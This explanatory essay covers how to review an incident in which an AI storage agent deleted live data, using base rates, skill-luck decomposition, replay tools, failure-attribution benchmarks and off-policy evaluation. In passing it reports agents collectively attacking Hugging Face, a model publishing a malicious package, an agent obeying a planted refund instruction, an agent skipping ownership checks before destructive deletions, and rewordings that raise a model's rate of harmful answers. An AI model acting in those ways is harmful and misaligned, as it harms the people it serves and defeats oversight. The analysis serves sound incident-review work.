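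All these calculations depend on the number of deletions, which the company may not know or may count wrongly. The sales team might not notice a missing volume for three months, so the company can't yet count the latest 3,000 deletions as uneventful. The total may also include many easy cases. If 1,900 of the 2,000 volumes were obviously empty, the agent lost 1 of the 100 that required any judgement.

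The number of losses may be wrong too. If nobody traces half of the destroyed data back to the agent, the true loss rate is 1 in 1,000, which is high enough that asking a person is the better policy.

Near misses would provide much more data, but companies rarely record them. An agent that skips 1 check in 20 makes about 50 unchecked deletions in every 1,000 but causes only about one loss. The company can count the unchecked deletions from its logs. Voluntary reports are a less reliable measure, because their number can rise just from people becoming more willing to report.

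The calculations also treat each deletion as an independent trial, but copies of one model tend to fail together. If office staff clear 40 names in one afternoon, the agent may destroy 40 volumes for the same reason, so the reviewer should look for a single cause. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each batch and ρ is the correlation within it. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 deletions provide about as much evidence as 690 independent ones. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were reading one another's messages, so their actions were even less independent. Using a different model as a second check may help less than expected. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve.

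The storage company needs a separate record for each version of the model. If the developer releases a new version every two months, the company sees only about 2,000 deletions from each one, and even a perfect record would rule out only loss rates above 1 in 667. The old version's record is still a reasonable starting point if little has changed, but the company may not know what has changed. A new system prompt or a new way of keeping ownership records can also make the old figures unreliable.

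Base rates are least useful when somebody is trying to make the agent fail. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble past ones, and warn that adversaries may adapt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings weren't meant to get around any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst of the 25 versions. An attacker would also try many versions and keep the one that worked.

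Someone who learns how the storage agent decides what to delete could get it to delete an idle volume by removing the owner's name. The rate of 1 in 2,000 wouldn't apply to volumes chosen this way, and thousands of uneventful deletions would be no reassurance. A single such loss would show that the rule can be exploited.

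## Re-running the incident to separate decision from chance

Two deletions can each destroy live data and leave the company $19,950 worse off, even though the agent checked for an owner before one and not before the other. A result from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, splits each loss into a part due to the agent's action and a part due to chance. A reviewer can estimate some of these parts by restoring the state before the decision and running the agent again.

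### Skill and luck

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who choose lottery numbers. One wins a million dollars and the other nothing. Neither choice was better in expectation, so the whole difference is luck. An agent's run is harder to divide into skill and luck because decisions and chance alternate. Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next situation according to fixed probabilities.

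Let V(s) be the average return from situation s onwards under a given policy. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the agent takes action a in that situation and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Nature's move has an advantage too. If nature picks situation s′, then:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − (average of V over all the situations nature could have picked)

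Q(s, a) is the immediate reward, r, plus the average value of the next situation. Adding B replaces that average with the value of the situation that actually followed, so at every step:

A + B = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Over a whole run, each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the following step. The value at the end is zero because there is nothing left to earn, and the rewards add up to the return, G. That leaves:

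G = V(s₀) + sum of the A terms + sum of the B terms

The return is therefore the policy's average, plus skill, plus luck. (Pan and Schölkopf also give later rewards less weight, which makes no difference for a single deletion.)

Suppose the storage agent's policy is to check each volume and then delete it. A deletion saves $50 at once, and chance determines whether somebody needed the data. After a check, that risk costs $10 on average, so the policy is worth $40 a volume, and an actual loss of $20,000 is $19,990 worse than average. Without a check, the average cost of the risk is $200, and the same loss is $19,800 worse than that.

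| Run | Policy's average | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, destroys live data | 40 | 0 | −19,990 | −19,950 |
| Skips the check, destroys live data | 40 | −190 | −19,800 | −19,950 |
| Checks, no harm | 40 | 0 | +10 | +50 |
| Skips the check, no harm | 40 | −190 | +200 | +50 |

The skill term reflects the fault, and it is −$190 whether or not the unchecked deletion did any harm. If the volume had held a $1 million database, and nothing the agent could see distinguished it from the other volumes, only the luck term would have changed.

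The $190 is small beside a loss of nearly $20,000, but it recurs every time the agent skips its check, whereas luck averages out to zero over many runs. Over 1,000 unchecked deletions, the $190 adds up to $190,000.

The skill term also doesn't depend on whether a check would have saved this particular volume. In the example, checking prevents about 19 in 20 of the losses that unchecked deletion causes. In the remaining case, the records list no owner, so the agent would have deleted the volume anyway. Given what the agent knew, skipping the check was equally bad in all 20 cases.

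### An agent that always skips the check

The calculation changes if the agent never checks. Its policy is then worth −$150 a volume, and the same loss splits into −$150 for the policy's average, $0 for skill and −$19,800 for luck. The agent followed its policy when it skipped the check, so the skill term shows no fault, even though the policy is the worst of the three the company considered.

In general, if an agent skips the check on a share q of its volumes, its policy is worth 40 − 190q, and the skill term for each skipped check is −190 × (1 − q). The fault therefore looks smaller the more often the agent commits it. The skill term is −$180.50 for an agent that skips 1 check in 20 and −$95 for one that skips half.

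A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by measuring the agent against the rule the company meant it to follow. Pan and Schölkopf's equation allows this because it holds for runs produced by any policy. With checked deletion as the standard, the agent that never checks gets −$190 on every volume.

The policy used as the standard may still be flawed. If a loss costs $60,000, asking a person is a better policy than checking and deleting, yet an agent that faithfully checks and deletes still has a skill term of 0. The decomposition measures only departures from the policy, so reviewers need to compare the policy with its alternatives to find a flaw in it.

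Pan and Schölkopf developed the equation to train agents, not to review incidents. Their method learns the skill and luck terms from many recorded runs, and they tested it on simplified versions of Atari games. A company reviewing one lost volume rarely has that much data, so it needs another way to estimate the terms.

### What a replay measures

In a replay, the reviewer restores the state before a decision and runs the agent forward again, with or without a change. Repeating this many times shows how likely the agent was to take each action. If the reviewer runs the storage agent 100 times from just before the check and it skips the check 5 times, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%, which is precise enough to tell whether the agent skips the check rarely or routinely.

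Replays are much less informative about luck, because they rerun the agent's decision on the same volume, which holds live data every time. If the agent checks, finds no owner and deletes the volume in all 100 replays, it destroys the data 100 times, even though the true risk of a checked deletion is 1 in 2,000. To estimate the luck term, the company has to use the base rate, which is how often other volumes that looked the same to the agent held live data.

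Replaying an incident can bring back the hindsight that a careful reviewer has tried to remove. If the reviewer replays the unlucky run but makes the agent ask a person before deleting, the person will probably catch the mistake. Asking then looks like the better policy, because the replay leaves out the downsides of asking about all the other volumes.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents open-source software for finding the step that caused a failure. The software records a run as a series of states, actions and tool results, followed by a user-defined outcome score between 0 and 1. The reviewer can then make any of five changes at a chosen step, and the agent makes all later decisions afresh.

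| Intervention | Example with the storage agent |
|---|---|
| Resample the action from the same policy | Let the agent decide again whether to check |
| Force an action | Make it check |
| Replace a tool's result | Return an owner's name in place of a blank |
| Edit the context | Add the cost of a loss to the instructions |
| Change the policy from that step on | Hand the run over to another model |

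Researchers can use the same changes to test an agent's motives, as in the experiments on Kimi and Mythos 5. To find a cause, Shah relies mainly on resampling. The software keeps the earlier steps unchanged, redraws one action, runs the agent to the end many times, and reports how often the runs end badly, with a confidence interval.

Suppose an agent that skips 1 check in 20 has destroyed a volume with a listed owner. It read the list of idle volumes, skipped the owner lookup, sent the delete command and reported the saving. If the reviewer resamples the lookup decision, the agent checks and spares the volume 95% of the time. Resampling the delete command changes almost nothing, because by then the agent has no reason to stop. But if the reviewer resamples the first step, reading the list, the agent also spares the volume 95% of the time, because it then decides afresh whether to look up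 the owner.

The size of the effect therefore can't show which step was responsible. Shah instead chooses the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment. Here that is the decision about the lookup. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent issues a full refund after reading a message containing a planted instruction to do so. The cause is the decision to refund, one step before the command that pays out the money.

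One weakness of the rule is that the step it selects depends partly on the number of re-runs, because smaller effects take more re-runs to distinguish from zero. Suppose the storage agent reconsiders at the delete command 2% of the time. A small experiment will miss this, and the rule will correctly select the lookup. With enough re-runs, the experiment will detect the effect and the rule will select the delete command instead, although deciding again there rarely helps. Reviewers should look at the size of each effect as well as the step that the rule selects.

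Resampling also has the same limitation as the skill term. If the records list no owner, an agent that always checks them will delete the volume in every re-run, so no step affects the outcome. An agent that never checks will also delete it every time. To distinguish the two, the reviewer has to force a check, which will save the volume if it has a listed owner and make no difference if it doesn't.

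### Dividing a failure between two steps

Some failures happen only when two things go wrong. Suppose the company loses data only when the agent skips both the ownership check and a backup. If the reviewer resamples the check and leaves the backup skipped, the check seems to account for the whole loss. If the reviewer resamples the backup and leaves the check skipped, the backup does too, so the two effects add up to about twice the loss. If the reviewer lets both steps vary, fixing either one alone seems to matter little.

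Shah's software uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among several players, to divide the responsibility among the steps. It fixes the steps at their recorded values one at a time, measures how much each one raises the chance of failure, and averages the results over the different orders in which it could fix them.

Shah tested this on an artificial system in which a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step is irrelevant. The figures imply that each of the two goes wrong 30% of the time when the software redraws it. If the software redraws both, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Holding one step at its failed outcome raises the chance to 30%, and holding both raises it to 100%. A step therefore adds 21 percentage points if the software holds it first and 70 if it holds it second, an average of 45.5. The software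 estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. Its total was 0.909, and the exact answer is 0.91.

In another artificial system, where one of three steps was decisive, the point-of-commitment rule picked the right step. These tests show that the calculations work when the true cause is known and the system is very small, but Shah didn't validate the software on real incidents. Real incidents also take more computation to analyse. Resampling each step of a 30-step run 100 times takes 3,000 partial runs. The number of combinations for the Shapley value doubles with each extra step, so the software has to estimate the value from a sample of combinations.

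### Reading the transcript instead

Giving a language model the transcript and asking which step caused the failure takes fewer resources. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people marked the step at fault. According to Shah, the best early method identified that step in about 14% of runs.

Current models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent GPT and Claude models on short runs, averaging 9 steps, and long ones, averaging 29. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra on 126 of the shorter runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that maps which steps used information from earlier ones, lists the suspicious steps, and traces how each error spread before choosing one step.

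| Runs | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 (Deng and colleagues) | Three models, each reading the whole transcript at once | 15–18% |
| Who&When, all 184 (Deng and colleagues) | DeFA, best result | 52.7% |
| Who&When, short runs (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 and Claude models | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 and Claude models | 25–39% |
| Who&When, 126 shorter runs (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% |
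| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs (Deng and colleagues) | Three models, each reading the whole transcript at once | 68–72% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs (Deng and colleagues) | DeFA, best result | 80.3% |

Many of the wrong answers are only one step away from the marked step. When Deng and colleagues accepted these answers, the accuracy of the models that read everything at once rose from 15–18% to about 46%. On long runs of 33 to 130 steps, though, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, and serious agent incidents are often much longer.

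The higher scores on Who&When Pro should be treated with caution. Each of the 12,326 failed runs in *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects an error, so the location of the error is certain. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the injected errors are easy to recognize from their wording. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone and can't compare one step with another. It found the error in 95–100% of runs on two of the benchmark's agent systems. On one of those systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found it in only 56–59% of runs.

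Xu and Gao also used a benchmark that mixes injected errors with ones that agents made on their own. A similar classifier found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a real incident.

Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. They used replay to look for the first action that made the correct result unreachable, and found one in only 66 cases, or 11%. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. By convention, such runs are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, regardless of what happened in the run,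 was therefore right 67–96% of the time on their data. On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

An unlucky deletion is a harder case for these tools, because the benchmarks assume that every failure contains a mistake. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have reversed the failure. By that definition, a checked deletion of live data is decisive, because keeping the volume would have saved the data. The tool has then found where the loss could have been prevented, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a finding of fault.

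Xia and colleagues' model only estimates what a corrected action would have done; it doesn't apply the correction and re-run the agent. They point out that changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, which can make conclusions from replays unstable. This instability is a good reason not to rely on a single re-run, but it is less of a problem for Shah's method, which runs the agent many times and reports how often each outcome occurs.

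Reading and replaying work well together. DeFA uses about nine model calls per run, so a company could use something like it to choose a few suspicious steps and then re-run only those.

### Checking that the replay is faithful

A replay is useful only if it restores everything that affected the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved a snapshot at each point, restored it, and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed script made all the decisions in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

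The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte. But the replay differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the replay produced different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored that position, all 24 replays matched.

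Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each snapshot, and in all 24 cases the five replays agreed with one another because they started from the same wrong position. Only comparing them with the original run, or with a fresh run from the beginning, exposed the error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by replaying it should publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored, unedited runs agree with the original. The researcher sets the acceptable rate in advance. A claim about the exact course of one run needs exact agreement, but matching frequencies within a stated margin are enough for a claim about how often something happens. They found no existing replay method, including Shah's, that reports such a certificate.

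The storage company needs only the second kind. It could restore a sample of ordinary deletions and see whether the agent skips its check about as often as it did the first time. If the rates differ, something is missing from the snapshot. For example, the agent's tool might use today's date to calculate how long a volume has gone without traffic, or somebody might have updated the ownership records since the incident.

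It isn't clear how much these errors matter in practice. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final result never changed, because the script retried failed tool calls until they worked. A reviewer who looked only at final results would have missed every difference but still reached the right conclusion about the outcome. A language model might instead skip the check after a failed lookup, which the experiment didn't test.

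### What a replay cannot recreate

Some actions can't be repeated safely, which is the most obvious obstacle to re-running an incident. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools that return fixed results, and the software doesn't cover real tools with side effects. The storage agent's delete command is easy to mock, since the mock only has to record the request and report success. It would be much harder to build a mock for Mythos 5, which published a malicious package. A mock repository would have to imitate whoever might download the package, and the model might detect that the repository was fake.

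Sampling only the next decision avoids some of this trouble. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, keep the recorded run up to a chosen point, edit what the model sees there, and compare its next actions with and without the edit. Those actions don't need to be carried out, so there are no side effects, and the runs can't diverge later for unrelated reasons. This method can measure how often the storage agent skips its check, but not whether the agent would have noticed its mistake later and restored the volume.

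Other people's reactions are harder to recover. If the storage agent never asked anyone about the volume, there is no record of what they would have said. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies in recorded conversations, one at a time, and replayed the user's original messages. Of 157 conversations that had ended in a wrong answer, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement led to a right one. But a real user might have responded differently to the new reply, an effect the study explicitly excludes. Rerunning a conversation can also change its result even without an edit, so they replayed some conversations unedited for comparison.

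When the original incident involved a person, a second model can play that person in the re-run, but the choice of model may affect the findings. Naagarajan and Streif had one language model play the customer and then switched to another. The score of a detector that looked for failed runs from their text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Similarly, an investigator who re-ran one of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would have to decide how hundreds of other agents would have answered its messages.

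Companies that rent a model don't control how it runs, which further complicates re-running an incident. Even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can give different answers to the same request, because small rounding errors depend on how the provider batches its work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparisons matched, while all 34 matched on a system they controlled. This rules out an exact replay on that service, but a reviewer can still measure how often the model takes a given action.

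If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, the reviewer can't measure even that. By the time the sales team notices its volume is gone, the company may be running a newer version with a different policy. If that version checks for an owner in all 100 re-runs, the company can be more confident about future deletions, but it has learned almost nothing about the agent that destroyed the data. The company could ask the provider to keep old versions available. It could also sample the agent's decisions on a fixed set of volumes whenever the version changes and record how often the agent skips the check, so that the record already exists when someone reports a loss.

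## Comparing the policy with its alternatives

Replaying the storage agent's run shows how often it checks for owners, but not whether the company should have given it a different rule. Another rule might do better on average across all the volumes the agent handles, or it might only have done better on the one that was lost. For example, asking a person would probably have saved that volume, but it does worse on average than the rule the agent had.

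The two answers are consistent, as a longer record shows. Suppose the agent checks and deletes 20,000 volumes and destroys live data ten times. A person catches four in five such mistakes, so asking each time would have prevented about eight of those losses, worth $160,000. It would also have cost 20,000 × $15, or $300,000, leaving the company $140,000 worse off, or $7 a volume. Reviewers who open only the ten files on lost volumes see the whole $160,000 benefit but only $150 of the cost.

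### Estimating an average from old records

The company could measure how well asking works by switching to it for a few months. Off-policy evaluation instead uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how another would perform, which helps when trying the other policy is expensive or dangerous.

The simplest method is importance sampling, the same reweighting that researchers use to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. Let μ be the policy that produced the records and π the policy the company wants to evaluate. Each recorded run gets a weight:

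w = product over all steps t of π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything the agent had seen and done by then. The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the n recorded returns:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ

The weights depend only on how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. The chance that a volume holds live data is the same under both policies, so it cancels out.

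The method works only if the recorded policy sometimes took the action that the new policy would take. If the storage agent never asked anyone, the company has no relevant cases to reweight. The company therefore has to plan ahead by making the agent ask about some volumes at random.

Suppose the agent asked a person in a random 10% of 20,000 cases. To evaluate a policy of always asking, the company gives each of the 2,000 cases where the agent asked a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and gives the rest a weight of 0. When the agent asks, a loss still occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, so the company should expect only 0.2 losses among those 2,000.

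| Losses among the 2,000 asked cases | Chance | Estimated worth of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | $35 a volume |
| 1 | 16% | $25 a volume |
| 2 or more | 2% | $15 a volume or less |

The estimates average $33, the true value, so the method is unbiased. But in the most likely result, all 2,000 asked cases return exactly $35. The standard error calculated from them is then zero, even though the company has learned little about the risk. By the rule of three, the loss rate could still be as high as 1 in 667, and asking would then be worth only $5.

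The other 18,000 cases give a better estimate for checked deletion. They should include about nine losses, and the estimate will usually fall within about $7 of the true $40. Even so, asking would appear better than checked deletion in roughly 6% of such records by chance.

Reviewers can also use the same record to evaluate rules that nobody had thought of when the agent was running. One such rule is to ask only about volumes whose owner's name was removed recently. Those volumes get a weight of 10 if the agent asked about them and 0 if it didn't. All other volumes get 0 if the agent asked and 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, if it didn't.

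Random selection matters because an agent choosing for itself would probably ask about the volumes that seemed risky. Those volumes are in fact riskier than the rest, so asking would look worse than it is. The weights can correct for this if the log gives the probability of asking in each case, but not if an employee picked the cases on an unrecorded hunch.

### The doubly robust estimator

A second approach is to predict what each action would return and average the predictions. Predictions can be wrong, so the doubly robust estimator corrects them with the recorded results. For a single decision in situation s, it is:

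V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ m(sᵢ) + wᵢ · (Gᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here q(s, a) is the predicted return of action a in situation s, and m(s) is the predicted return of the new policy in the same situation. The term in round brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose the company predicts that asking is worth only $20 a volume. The 2,000 asked cases, with no losses, each return $35, which is $15 more than predicted. Weighting these differences by 10 and averaging over all 20,000 cases gives a correction of $15, so the estimate rises to $35 despite the bad prediction.

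A good prediction can also make up for bad weights. If the agent really asked in 12% of cases but the log records 10%, importance sampling estimates the value of asking at $39.60 on average, which is a fifth too high. If the company had correctly predicted $33, the misses would average zero whatever the weights, and the doubly robust estimate would still average $33. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

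The estimator does not solve the problem of rare losses. Even when the company starts with the correct prediction of $33, 2,000 asked cases without a loss still raise the estimate to $35. The estimator helps more with ordinary variation, such as a sample that happens to include many large volumes with unusually high savings.

For rare losses, the company would do better to measure the parts of the risk separately. Asking fails when a volume with no owner holds live data and the person asked misses it. The company can already estimate how often such volumes are live from 18,000 cases. To measure how often people miss them, it could blank the owner's name on 200 protected copies of live volumes and include them among the volumes it asks people about. If people catch 160, they miss between 15% and 26%. With 1 volume in 2,000 live, the expected loss from asking is then between $1.50 and $2.60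 a volume, a far narrower range than the 2,000 cases where the agent asked can give. People may be more careful, though, if they know about the test.

### Longer runs and language models

The storage agent makes one important decision per volume. When an agent makes several in a run, their weights multiply. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one took 10% of the time, three such steps give a weight of 1,000, and only about 1 in 1,000 recorded runs contributes to the estimate.

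This is much worse for language-model agents because their actions are text, which can be worded in countless ways. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested the standard methods on agents that answered questions, did simulated science and household tasks, and shopped online. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one run could outweigh all the others combined.

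Their alternative is a world model, a program trained on recorded runs to predict what the environment will return after each action. The new agent interacts with the world model instead of the real system. To get policies of different quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then scored how well each method's ranking of the policies matched the ranking from real runs, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

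| Method | Average rank correlation over six setups |
|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps the estimate from becoming extremely large. Liu and colleagues attribute the method's apparently decent score partly to rounding errors, since a single run often had nearly all the weight. The older methods did badly even when given the recorded agent's exact probabilities, which a company often lacks.

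The world model's results are promising but rest on very few comparisons. Five of the six setups ranked only five policies each, and in one the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The study also tested only how policies ranked, not the size of the differences between them, and a storage company needs to know whether asking is worth $33 or $43. A world model trained on a record with ten losses would also have few examples of losses to learn from.

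Companies that rent a model may not be able to see its probabilities. In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) present a method that doesn't need them. It estimates how good a newer model's answers are from a few human ratings of an older model's answers. The method matches the two models' answers by meaning and uses the human ratings to correct predicted scores, much as a doubly robust estimator does. They report better estimates than existing methods on both artificial and real tasks.

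### What would have happened this time

The sales team wants to know whether asking would have saved their data, which averages can't show. Courts face the same kind of question in medical malpractice cases. Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach in care.

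One way to work out an answer is to use a structural causal model, in which earlier events and hidden chance factors fully determine each event. For the lost volume, the chance factors that matter are whether it held live data and whether a person asked about it would have recognized this. The calculation has three steps.

1. Infer the hidden factors from what happened. The loss shows that the volume was live, which had only a 1 in 2,000 chance beforehand. Nobody asked a person, so the chance that one would have recognized the data stays at 4 in 5.
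2. Change the policy. The agent now asks before deleting, and everything else stays the same.
3. Recompute the result with the same hidden factors. The person saves the volume with probability 80%.

The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from a fresh trial of the new policy. A fresh trial would draw another volume, almost certainly an empty one with nothing to save.

Oberst and Sontag prove that if the causal model is right, averaging these counterfactual results over all recorded runs gives the new policy's expected value. The eight prevented losses and 20,000 questions at the start of this section are an example. A counterfactual for one lost volume therefore belongs in the comparison between policies, but makes up only one part in 20,000 of it.

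### Why data cannot settle it

The 80% figure depends on the assumption that asking a person can't cause a loss that checked deletion would have avoided. That is easy to accept here, but in many other cases each alternative can succeed where the other fails, and no amount of data can then determine the figure.

Suppose people miss 20% of live volumes when the company asks about them by email, and 10% when it asks by phone. The company has tested both methods on thousands of volumes, so these rates are exact. After an email, someone approves the deletion of a live volume. Would a phone call have prevented the deletion?

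| Assumption about the hidden factors | Chance that a call would have saved it |
|---|---|
| Calls catch everything that emails catch, and half of the rest | 50% |
| Success by one method is unrelated to success by the other | 90% |
| The two methods never miss the same volume | 100% |

All three assumptions fit the test results perfectly. To tell them apart, the company would have to ask the same person about the same volume both ways, each time as if for the first time, which is impossible. More tests would make the 20% and 10% estimates more precise but would never show how the misses overlap.

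Calls miss fewer volumes under every assumption, so the choice of assumption doesn't affect which method the company should adopt. It does matter when someone has to say whether the email caused this loss, for example to decide on compensation. An investigator who gives a single percentage should also give the assumption behind it.

### The Gumbel-max method

Oberst and Sontag propose one way to choose among the possible assumptions. Their method imagines that nature picks each outcome by a particular procedure. It takes the logarithm of each outcome's probability, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution (a standard distribution for extreme values), and picks the outcome with the highest total:

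outcome = the i with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ

This method reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find a counterfactual, the analyst draws sets of random numbers that would have produced what actually happened, replaces the original probabilities with those under the new policy, and checks which outcome now has the highest total for each set.

The result satisfies counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change to another only if the new policy makes the other outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. With two possible outcomes, a better method therefore never fails where a worse one would have succeeded. The Gumbel-max answer for the telephone call is therefore 50%.

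Oberst and Sontag chose the rule to exclude strange answers. In one of their examples, the second of four possible outcomes occurs. Changing the action leaves the probability of the second outcome at 25%, lowers that of the third from 30% to 25%, and raises that of the fourth from 20% to 50%. One causal model that fits the data implies that the third outcome would have occurred instead, even though the change made it less likely. Another model that fits the data equally well implies that the fourth would have occurred.

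Stability is a reasonable default for a patient whose underlying condition affects every treatment in the same way. It is less convincing for emails and calls, because people who ignore their email may answer the phone, and vice versa. The assumption comes from outside the data, so it needs to be justified for each application.

### Picking episodes to read

The method's most practical use is choosing which past cases an expert should read. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation tracked heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and doctors could give antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation. A patient went home when all four signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and died if three were abnormal at once.

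The simulated doctors treated 1,000 patients and made very good decisions, except that they took a random action 5% of the time. The researchers then hid the glucose readings and whether each patient had diabetes, built a model of the disease from the remaining data, and used it to find a new treatment policy. They expected this policy to do worse than the doctors because it lacked important information, and it did when they tested it on new simulated patients.

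Off-policy evaluation gave the opposite result. The new policy scored higher than the doctors under both weighted importance sampling and simulation with the learned model. The average of the Gumbel-max counterfactuals favored the new policy just as much, since it relied on the same model.

The counterfactuals for individual patients revealed the mistake. In 10% of cases the patient had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. When the researchers compared one such case with the full chart, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Few patients had glucose problems, so the model had learned that anyone whose other three signs were normal would go home once treatment stopped.

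The researchers knew what they had hidden, so finding the flaw was easier for them than it would be for a hospital. But the approach suits agents well. A company considering a new deletion rule could have a model estimate how the outcome of each recorded deletion would have differed under that rule, then read the cases with the largest estimated improvements. If those include volumes that the rule could not have identified as live but supposedly would have saved, the model is flawed.

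Agents' records also have a gap like the hidden glucose. A log can include everything the agent saw, but not what a person knew when approving a deletion. A new policy learned from those approvals may copy the person's decisions without the knowledge that made them safe.

### Counterfactuals for language-model agents

For an agent built on a language model, the chance factors include the random draws behind each word. To estimate what the agent would have done in a different situation, a reviewer can keep those draws, in Gumbel-max form, and change only the prompt. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead. Suppose an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The prompt is then changed so that the agent meets a lion and option 2 is to confront it. Keeping the draws makes the agent more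 likely to choose option 2 again, so a cautious agent can appear reckless.

Their solution is to carry over the meaning of the action, here caution, instead of its wording. They tested it on 250 short biographies by GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, which they altered to write about women instead of men. The person's profession changed in 40% of cases when they kept the word-level draws and in 4% when they carried over the profession as the meaning. But someone has to choose which meaning to preserve, and a different choice could give a different counterfactual.

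*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues for dropping the fixed draws. On this view, a counterfactual answer from a language model has the same probabilities as an ordinary answer to the changed prompt, so a reviewer can run the model again. Rerunning is also the only option for most companies that rent a model, because the Gumbel-max approach requires a particular way of sampling.

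Rerunning the model doesn't recover the hidden conditions around it, which can matter more. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network from plain-language instructions. To estimate how the network would have performed on the same day with a different instruction, the researchers inferred the unobserved conditions from the recorded performance, kept the model's random draws, and reran the agent with the new instruction in a simplified simulator.

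The "real" network was a detailed simulation, so the researchers could rerun it with the same random seed to get the right answer. Over 100 tests, their method's average error in data speed was 0.15. The error was 0.28 when they tried the new instruction in the detailed simulation under fresh conditions, and 0.33 when they did so in the simplified one. Using information about the original day reduced the error more than using a more accurate simulator did. A company can rarely check its own counterfactuals this way, because it can't rerun the day.

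### Waymo's reference driver

Makers of self-driving cars already use comparisons of this kind when explaining crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares its cars with a simulated human driver who is sober, watches the road and never misses a developing danger. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) uses NIEON as the pass mark for tests in which the car must respond to a danger caused by another road user. The model's reaction times come from human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and they depend on how quickly the situation developed. Waymo can adjust these times to make the test stricter or easier.

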